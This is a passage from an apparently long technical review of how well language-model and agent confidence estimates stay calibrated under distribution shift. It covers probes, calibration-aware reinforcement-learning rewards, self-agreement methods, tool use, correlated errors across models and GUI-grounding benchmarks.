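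| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, but it did worse on most of the new data. It had probably learned which TriviaQA topics were hard, which is little use elsewhere. On GSM8K, where answering takes several steps of reasoning, all three methods performed close to chance, and more trivia questions didn't help the probe.

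The study measured only AUROC. The probe's score is a distance, so a developer would have to use labelled data to convert it to a probability before checking its calibration.

Other studies find that probes lose accuracy as questions become less like those they were trained on. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions that need commonsense reasoning, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on ARC. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes work reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently in other domains. A change of writing style alone can reduce accuracy. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the AUROC of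 probes trained on medical questions in a textbook style fell by an average of 0.095 in three other styles.

Fewer studies measure a probe's calibration after a shift. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports AUROC and ECE for probes on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both stayed good when probes trained on GSM8K were tested on MATH, another mathematics dataset, and vice versa. The probes were less well calibrated on the harder problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, and unreliable when trained on logic puzzles and tested on mathematics.

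*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss of calibration. A linear probe trained on answers to HotpotQA questions had an ECE of 0.10 on that dataset and an average ECE of 0.38 on six others. Its AUROC fell only from 0.55 to 0.53, because the probe could barely rank answers even on HotpotQA. A developer who looked only at the change in AUROC would have missed the worse calibration.

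*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports more favourable results. On held-out forecasting questions, a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.287 for verbalized confidence. On 580 competition mathematics problems from outside the training distribution, the study's probes still ranked answers better than token probabilities did, and were better calibrated where the token probabilities had deteriorated.

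### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, although adjusting the temperature corrected much of this on several tests.

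Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=Y-(q-Y)^2$$

The second term is the squared error that the Brier score averages. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals

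$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some proper scoring rules lack this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by deliberately giving an answer certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

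Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The other datasets covered trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other datasets |
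|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, with token probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered ECE on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but raised it on the new datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. RLCR was the best calibrated in both settings, but its ECE was seven times as high on the new datasets as on HotpotQA. On the new datasets, its AUROC was only 0.01 lower and its average Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50% confidence.

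Training on mathematics transferred less well. RLCR's ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on five other datasets. Its Brier score on those five was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50% confidence. A variant first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty had a lower ECE on the other datasets, 0.18, but its accuracy on them was 7 points lower.

Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers told the HotpotQA version of RLCR to skip the analysis of its uncertainty, its average ECE on the new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39. RLCR also remained inconsistent on new tasks: when it gave several different answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right.

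### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that a reasoning model needs two confidence estimates. Before reasoning, the model can only judge how likely it is to solve this kind of problem, but afterwards it can judge its particular answer. CALIBER therefore rewards the first estimate for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second for matching whether this attempt succeeded.

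The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested the later confidence estimate on GPQA (hard science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts). For comparison, they also trained the same models with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR and simplified versions of other methods. One simplified version, CoCA-lite, has the model state its confidence only before reasoning.

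| ECE | Mathematics (familiar) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, CoCA-lite | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
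| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE of all the methods on GPQA and TriviaQA at both model sizes. The 30-billion-parameter model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics. On SimpleQA, however, both models were right only about 5% of the time, so reporting zero confidence on every question would have given an ECE of about 0.05. CALIBER's average confidence there must have been roughly 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one.

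A low ECE was not always informative. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter CALIBER model had an AUROC of 0.585 and a Brier score of 0.246. Assigning every answer a confidence of 38%, the model's actual accuracy, would have given a better Brier score of 0.236.

CoCA-lite shows that a good calibration result on familiar data can be misleading. On mathematics, the 30-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.508. Its accuracy was 83% on mathematics, 61% on GPQA, 62% on TriviaQA and 5% on SimpleQA. All four of its calibration errors match those of a model that gives every answer a confidence of about 0.80. Such a model has a low ECE only where about 80% of its answers are correct.

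Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that the early estimate had to predict the individual answer and the later one the general success rate. For the smaller model, the swap made no real difference on mathematics (ECE was 0.024 with it and 0.028 without), but it raised ECE on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. ECE rose for both models on all three new datasets. Tests on the training domain alone would not have shown which version of the smaller model was better.

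### Agreement between two answers

RLCR and CALIBER need correct answers to learn from. BASC, introduced in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026), uses a model's agreement with itself instead. It asks the model each calibration question twice and records whether the two answers match. A single comparison is very noisy, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model repeats such answers. Once fitted, BASC needs only one response to each new question.

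The simplest version, BASC-TP, scores a response by its average token probability. BASC then fits a rising step curve that converts this score into the observed rate of agreement. BASC-L first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's activations, then fits the curve to those predictions.

The researchers tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the methods on one dataset and tested them on that dataset or another of the same kind. The mathematics datasets were GSM8K and PolyMath, which contains problems in several languages.

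| Average ECE | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, other dataset | Factual questions, same dataset | Factual questions, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| BASC-TP | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC-L | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

When BASC-TP was fitted and tested on the same mathematics dataset, it more than halved the ECE of raw token probabilities. When it was applied to the other dataset, its ECE tripled to 0.140, which was higher than that of the uncorrected probabilities. Its Brier score was also worse, at 0.153 against 0.127. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between the datasets, which would make the fitted curve wrong for the new dataset.

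An outdated correction is most dangerous when the original error is small. The same kind of mismatch did less harm on factual questions because the raw probabilities were so far off, and a curve fitted on the wrong dataset still lowered ECE from 0.290 to 0.180. BASC-TP also helped when the language of the mathematics problems changed, reducing ECE from 0.135 to 0.081.

BASC-L was more reliable than BASC-TP on new datasets, but on mathematics it was only slightly better than raw token probabilities. Measuring agreement directly among 100 responses to each new question requires no fitted curve, and this method's calibration did not worsen when the dataset changed. However, it takes far too much computation for most uses, and its ECE of 0.14 on factual questions shows that agreement does not guarantee correctness, since a model can repeat the same false answer many times.

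### Larger and commercial models

Some evidence suggests that confidence transfers better in larger models. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) ranked unfamiliar questions better as models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Cencerrado and colleagues got the most consistent probe results across datasets from their largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. But CALIBER's 30-billion-parameter model was better calibrated than the smaller one only on GPQA, and was worse calibrated on TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

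The 2025 and 2026 studies of reinforcement learning and agreement tested only models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and none measured how a leading commercial model's calibration changes from one subject to another. Outside researchers can't train probes on a commercial model without access to its activations, and many providers don't expose token probabilities. Researchers can collect verbalized confidence without either, as Kaddour and colleagues did with GPT-5.2-Codex, but only for software repairs.

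## How an agent's setting differs from a classifier's, and what tools do to its confidence

An image classifier makes one prediction per photograph, and that prediction doesn't affect the photographs that follow. An agent acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it sees next. This difference affects how an agent's confidence becomes miscalibrated, how developers can measure the error, and which remedies for classifiers they can use.

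### Actions, feedback and whole runs

An agent that opens the wrong file reads it, bases its plan on it and keeps the contents in its history. An agent's mistakes can lead it into situations that are rare in successful runs. Distribution shift can therefore arise within a run even if the environment has not changed.

The environment also gives the agent feedback. An error message can expose a mistake, but Lin and colleagues point out that a tool call with a plausible but wrong argument may return a normal-looking result. The agent may then treat that result as correct.

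Lin and colleagues measured how well agents recover from errors in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. They counted an action as an error if it increased the number of steps remaining, as calculated by a built-in planner. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made 512 runs of up to 50 steps. In the 201 runs with an error, the first one came about a third of the way through, and the agent's average confidence in that action was 0.86. The agent later regained the lost progress in 60% of these runs, but only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on recovery.

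An agent's success is judged over a whole run. If a run needs every step to succeed, and each step does so 99% of the time, independently of the others, then a 10-step run succeeds 90% of the time, a 50-step run 61% and a 100-step run 37%. Single steps often can't be clearly labeled right or wrong, because the value of an action can depend on what happens later.

Labelled agent runs are also slow to collect. Guo and colleagues fitted their corrections on 5,000 held-out images. Kaddour and colleagues had 100 software tasks, each of which could take an agent about 15 minutes, and one of their three models solved only 22 of them.

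### Calibrated steps and an uncalibrated run

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that multiplying the confidences of a run's steps can give the wrong chance of success for the run, even when every step is calibrated. Suppose a run has two steps, both of which must succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated at each step, and the product is 0.25. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

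For steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

$$\Pr(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With the coin, $\rho$ is 1 or −1, and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 or 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Multiplication works if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. When both steps need heads, for example, the factors are 0.5 and 1.

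The example also depends on what counts as a successful step. Lin and colleagues consider an alternative label, under which a step succeeds if the run can still be completed. When the two steps need opposite faces, the first step can never succeed under this label, so a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. They conclude that the label removes the problem, but it does so only in this case. When both steps need heads, each step is still calibrated at 0.5 and the product is still wrong. The label is also hard to use, because nobody can observe during a run whether it can still succeed.

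In ALFWorld, errors tended to cluster in the same runs, so more runs were error-free than if errors at different steps had been independent. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's success rates for the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of getting that far without an error, but 62% of runs did. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

Multiplying an agent's stated confidences also compounds small errors in them. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence at each of 20 steps but succeeds at each only 97% of the time. If the steps are independent, the product of its confidences is 82%, but the run succeeds only 54% of the time. Lin and colleagues observed this compounding when a model answered questions in chains of four. Its expected calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence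 in single answers had about ten times the effect of the links.

### Confidence late in a run

An agent can instead estimate at every step how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues collected such estimates on ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, where the agent looked up articles to answer questions. The gaps below are average confidence minus the success rate, so positive values mean overconfidence.

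| Agent and task | Runs that succeed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 estimates, fewer than for the others. The runs that last longest mostly fail, so a calibrated agent would become less confident as a run went on. An agent whose confidence stays the same can therefore become more overconfident. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of its three-step runs but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

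Pooling all the steps hides this pattern. Qwen2.5-32B's overall ECE was 0.125, an average of early underconfidence and late overconfidence. A single correction fitted to all its estimates lowered the ECE to 0.028 but left the gaps in the late steps almost unchanged.

On ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted eventual success better than the agents' stated confidence did. Its AUROC was about 0.76 for both models, compared with 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence and 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B's. On HotpotQA, where Gemini's runs were short and similar in length, the step number was no better than guessing, and the model's stated confidence did better. A confidence signal should therefore at least predict success better than the step number does before anyone relies on it.

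### Overconfidence on ordinary coding tasks

Agents are often overconfident even without a deliberate distribution shift. Kaddour and colleagues tested three commercial models on the same 100 software repairs. At several points, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. For the estimates in the final column, that agent was told to look for bugs before judging the finished patch.

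| Model | Tasks solved | Before starting | Three quarters through | Finished patch | Finished patch, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Confidence fell during the work, but by similar amounts in successful and failing runs, so the drop was a poor predictor of the outcome. Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates equally for good and bad patches. It lowered the other two models' estimates more for bad patches, but neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

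In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested on 1,140 short Python tasks overestimated its success rate before starting, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Ten models then attempted 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chances after every call. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

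The two studies differ on whether confidence rises or falls during a run. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that had read the record of the run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three of its methods, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen. That tendency could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

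Failing changed the models' decisions more than their stated confidence. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, on which it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. After seeing their own failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose.

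Underconfident image models became better calibrated when shift lowered their accuracy, but an agent that starts out overconfident would not get this benefit. GPT-5.2-Codex starts with an average estimate of 73% and a success rate of 35%, a gap of 38 points. If unfamiliar tasks lowered these to 68% and 20%, the gap would grow to 48 points. It would shrink only if confidence fell more than the success rate, or if the new tasks were easier. Claude Opus 4.5 was 10 points underconfident three quarters of the way through its runs, so a small drop in its success rate could have improved its calibration at that point. But its AUROC was only 0.52, so its estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. A developer could also lower an agent's confidence on purpose, as Roschewitz and colleagues did for image models with pictures of textures.

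### Search and code interpreters

Tools can change an agent's confidence even when the task stays the same. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in three set-ups: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They measured the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

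| Task and tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Instructed | Trained | Accuracy: no tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% |
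| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat whatever text it finds as evidence. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved mathematics problems.

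Confidence in wrong answers is only part of calibration. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, training with search raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%. The trained agent's ECE was 0.528. The ECE of the model without tools was about 0.72, if it was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones. Search probably improved overall calibration on this dataset while making the remaining errors harder to notice.

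### Rewarding calibration in agents that use tools

Xuan and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence through training. They started from the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues and gave its calibration term an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$R=Y-\lambda(q-Y)^2$$

Under the original reward, with $\lambda=1$, right and wrong answers both earn 0 if the stated confidence is zero. An agent that has a 20% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly can expect only 0.04, so it has little reason to try. In training, the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3% with this reward, compared with 43.1% under ordinary reinforcement learning, though its ECE was low, at 0.091. With $\lambda=1/3$, accuracy recovered to 44.5%, but ECE rose to 0.307.

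Their own alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), keeps right and wrong answers apart:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the confidence with the highest expected reward is

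$$q=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)}$$

The best confidence equals $p$ only if $\beta_1=\beta_2$. If $\beta_2$ were twice $\beta_1$, the best confidence for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would be 33%, so the reward would train underconfidence. With equal weights $\beta$, an honest attempt earns an average reward of $p+\beta p^2$, which is at least 0.2 when $p$ is 20%.

The researchers trained three small models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a search engine over a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested the agents on SimpleQA-verified, 1,000 short factual questions from outside the training data, first with the same search engine and then with live web search.

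| Agent and reward | Natural Questions: ECE | SimpleQA, local search: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA, live search: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 | 76.2% | 0.213 | 0.659 |
| 3B, MSCR | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 | 76.2% | 0.175 | 0.823 |
| 4B, ordinary | 0.452 | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 | 85.3% | 0.140 | 0.825 |
| 4B, MSCR | 0.272 | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 | 85.0% | 0.034 | 0.765 |
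| 7B, ordinary | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 | 70.3% | 0.204 | 0.831 |
| 7B, MSCR | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 | 71.0% | 0.176 | 0.790 |

With local search, MSCR greatly reduced ECE on the new questions while barely lowering accuracy. The trained agents were even better calibrated on SimpleQA than on Natural Questions. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on SimpleQA, perhaps because a search for an obscure fact more often turns up nothing relevant.

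The results with live search are weaker evidence of transfer than Xuan and colleagues suggest. Live search roughly doubled accuracy, which by itself brings an overconfident agent closer to calibration. The ordinary 3B agent's ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213 without any calibration training, even though its average confidence was probably about 0.96 in both settings. MSCR's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 0.418 to 0.038 for the 3B model and from 0.291 to 0.028 for the 7B model. MSCR also had a lower AUROC than ordinary training for the 4B and 7B models. The experiment does not show how the agents would behave if the new search tool were worse than the old one.

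The 3B agent's confidence may also be of limited use for setting thresholds. Its ECE and Brier score were nearly identical on every question set. The two are equal for an agent that only states 0% or 100%, so this agent probably gave mostly extreme values. Such an agent would make almost the same decisions at a threshold of 0.6 as at 0.9.

MSCR also helped a 3B agent with a code interpreter. On MATH-500, its ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057. The agent remained extremely overconfident on the harder AIME problems, where its ECE fell from 0.692 to 0.573 for 2024 and from 0.687 to 0.519 for 2025. All these models are small, and Xuan and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave the same way.

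### Familiar and unfamiliar tools

Having a tool and being unfamiliar with it could each affect an agent's confidence. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare the same agent on the same tasks without a tool, with a familiar tool, and with an equally capable tool it had not used before. Xuan and colleagues' comparison of set-ups measures the combined effect of having a tool and learning to use it. Their switch to live search changed both the tool's familiarity and the quality of its results.

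Direct evidence on unfamiliar tools is scarce. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) studied whether a small classifier can predict if a single tool call is correct. The classifier decodes a draft of the call from each of the model's internal layers and measures how closely each draft resembles the final call. It combines these similarities with the probability of the call's tokens. A call that develops gradually over the later layers may be more trustworthy than one that changes abruptly near the end.

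The test data covered 50 programming interfaces (APIs), and the researchers trained one version of the classifier to work on APIs it had not seen. The table gives a smoothed form of ECE for logistic regression and for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

| Model | Token probability alone | Logistic regression: familiar APIs | New APIs | Random forest: familiar APIs | New APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
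| Llama3-8B | 0.184 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.229 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.312 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.061 |

Logistic regression was almost as well calibrated on new APIs as on familiar ones. The more flexible random forest lost more calibration but still did far better than token probabilities. These results are encouraging, but the shift was mild. The APIs came from one synthetic dataset, and the model normally saw eight worked examples before each call, so it may have been familiar with APIs that were new to the classifier. The study also scored single calls by exact match with a reference, so it doesn't show whether confidence in a whole run would transfer.

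### Repeated runs of one agent

Running an agent several times on the same task and measuring how much the runs agree is the equivalent of a deep ensemble that takes the least compute. But unlike the members of an ensemble, repeated runs share all their weights, so they differ only through random choices of words and actions and through variation in the environment. If the model has learned something false about a website, every run may act on it.

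Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested this approach with five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, including airline, retail and telecom customer service. They compared each run with three more runs of the same task. The AUROCs below measure how well each signal predicted whether the original run succeeded. Each AUROC is an average across models and datasets, using the signal's best variant for each combination, which favours signals with many variants.

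| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The model's own assessment of its run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Similarity of the runs' closing messages | Three runs | 0.603 |
| Similarity of the runs' actions | Three runs | 0.705 |
| A second model's verdict on whether the runs had the same outcome | Three runs and three model calls | 0.686 |

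Agreement in actions did slightly better than the model's own assessment, but it needed three more complete runs. No signal was reliable everywhere. Agreement in outcomes, for example, had an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecom tasks, which means that failing runs there tended to agree more than successful ones.

The success rate can explain this reversal. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on every task, all successful runs have the same outcome, and two failing runs have the same outcome with probability $s$. Another run then agrees with a successful run with probability $p$, and with a failing run with probability $(1-p)s$. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, so these probabilities would be 0.74 and at most 0.26. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so agreement would be a sign of failure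 if two failing runs had the same outcome more than about 12% of the time. Moving to a harder environment could therefore turn agreement from a sign of success into a sign of failure.

Much of the useful disagreement develops during a run. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the history of GPT-4o-mini's airline runs fixed and resampled only the next action, the AUROC was at most 0.588. An agent would have to repeat whole runs to get the stronger signal, which is impractical if its actions have lasting effects.

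### Several models together

Different models don't share weights, but they may still make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models on a public collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they were more accurate or came from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although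 the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that a tempting wrong option will attract many models, so researchers should compare a pair's agreement with how strongly the same option attracts other models. The evidence that models from different companies share their most confident errors is also weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a Claude model on 46 hard science questions, only 12 of which both models got wrong. Where they chose the same wrong answer, their average confidences were about 0.85 and 0.78, but the overlap was not statistically significant.

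These studies used questions with fixed answers, but Kaddour and colleagues found a similar problem with coding agents. Before any work began, their three models agreed on 87% of tasks about whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Averaging doesn't help when all the estimates are too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates made before and after the work had separate ECEs of 0.35 and 0.42, and their average had an ECE of 0.37. Using the lower of the two estimates gave an ECE of 0.32. Instructions to look for problems reduced agreement among the three models to 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

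## Confidence signals on unfamiliar screens and websites

Many agents operate software by looking at screenshots. To press a button, the agent's model must turn an instruction into screen coordinates, a step called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. A single click is clearly right or wrong, so researchers can use it to compare confidence signals without the complications of a whole run. They have done this on very different kinds of software, but they have mostly measured how well each signal ranks correct clicks above incorrect ones, and rarely whether its probabilities stay accurate.

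### Twenty-seven methods on four sets of screenshots

The broadest comparison is ARGUS, a benchmark from *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026). Each item has a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the target, and a click is correct if it lands inside the box. Of its four datasets, ScreenSpot-V2 covers consumer apps and websites, ScreenSpot-Pro covers professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, and the other two cover desktop software.

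| Accuracy | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3% | 27.4% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.7% | 44.7% | 53.5% | 28.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 87.8% | 40.7% | 51.3% | 21.4% |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.5% | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 34.1% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 44.4% |

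The last three rows understate what the closed models can do, because each model had one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.4 reaches 85.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it can crop and enlarge the screenshot.

For the four open models, the researchers tested 27 ways of estimating whether a click is wrong. Some use the model's token probabilities, its attention patterns or its hidden activations. Others use the model's stated confidence, the agreement across five repeats of the click, or whether the click moves when the instruction is reworded or the image is slightly altered.

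Methods based on hidden activations were the most dependable, with the highest AUROC (0.76 to 0.89) on 13 of the 16 combinations of open model and dataset. The best were two probes (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and a measure of an activation's distance from those of correct clicks, corrected for its distance from clicks in general. Without that correction, the distance measure performed close to chance.

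Agreement among repeated clicks was much less stable. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it had an AUROC of 0.795 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.505 for the 72-billion-parameter one.

The best method also depended on what it was used for. The same method was best at both detecting wrong clicks and ranking them by distance from the target in only 2 of the 16 combinations. The distance matters because a near miss may do nothing, while a click on an unrelated button may do harm.

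### What carried over from one dataset to another

To study transfer, Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Comparison | Pairs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same open model, different dataset | 24 | 0.79 |
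| Same dataset, different open model | 24 | 0.69 |
| All combinations of open model and dataset | 120 | 0.705 |
| Open model and closed model, same dataset | 12 | 0.08 |
| All combinations of closed model and dataset | 66 | 0.13 |

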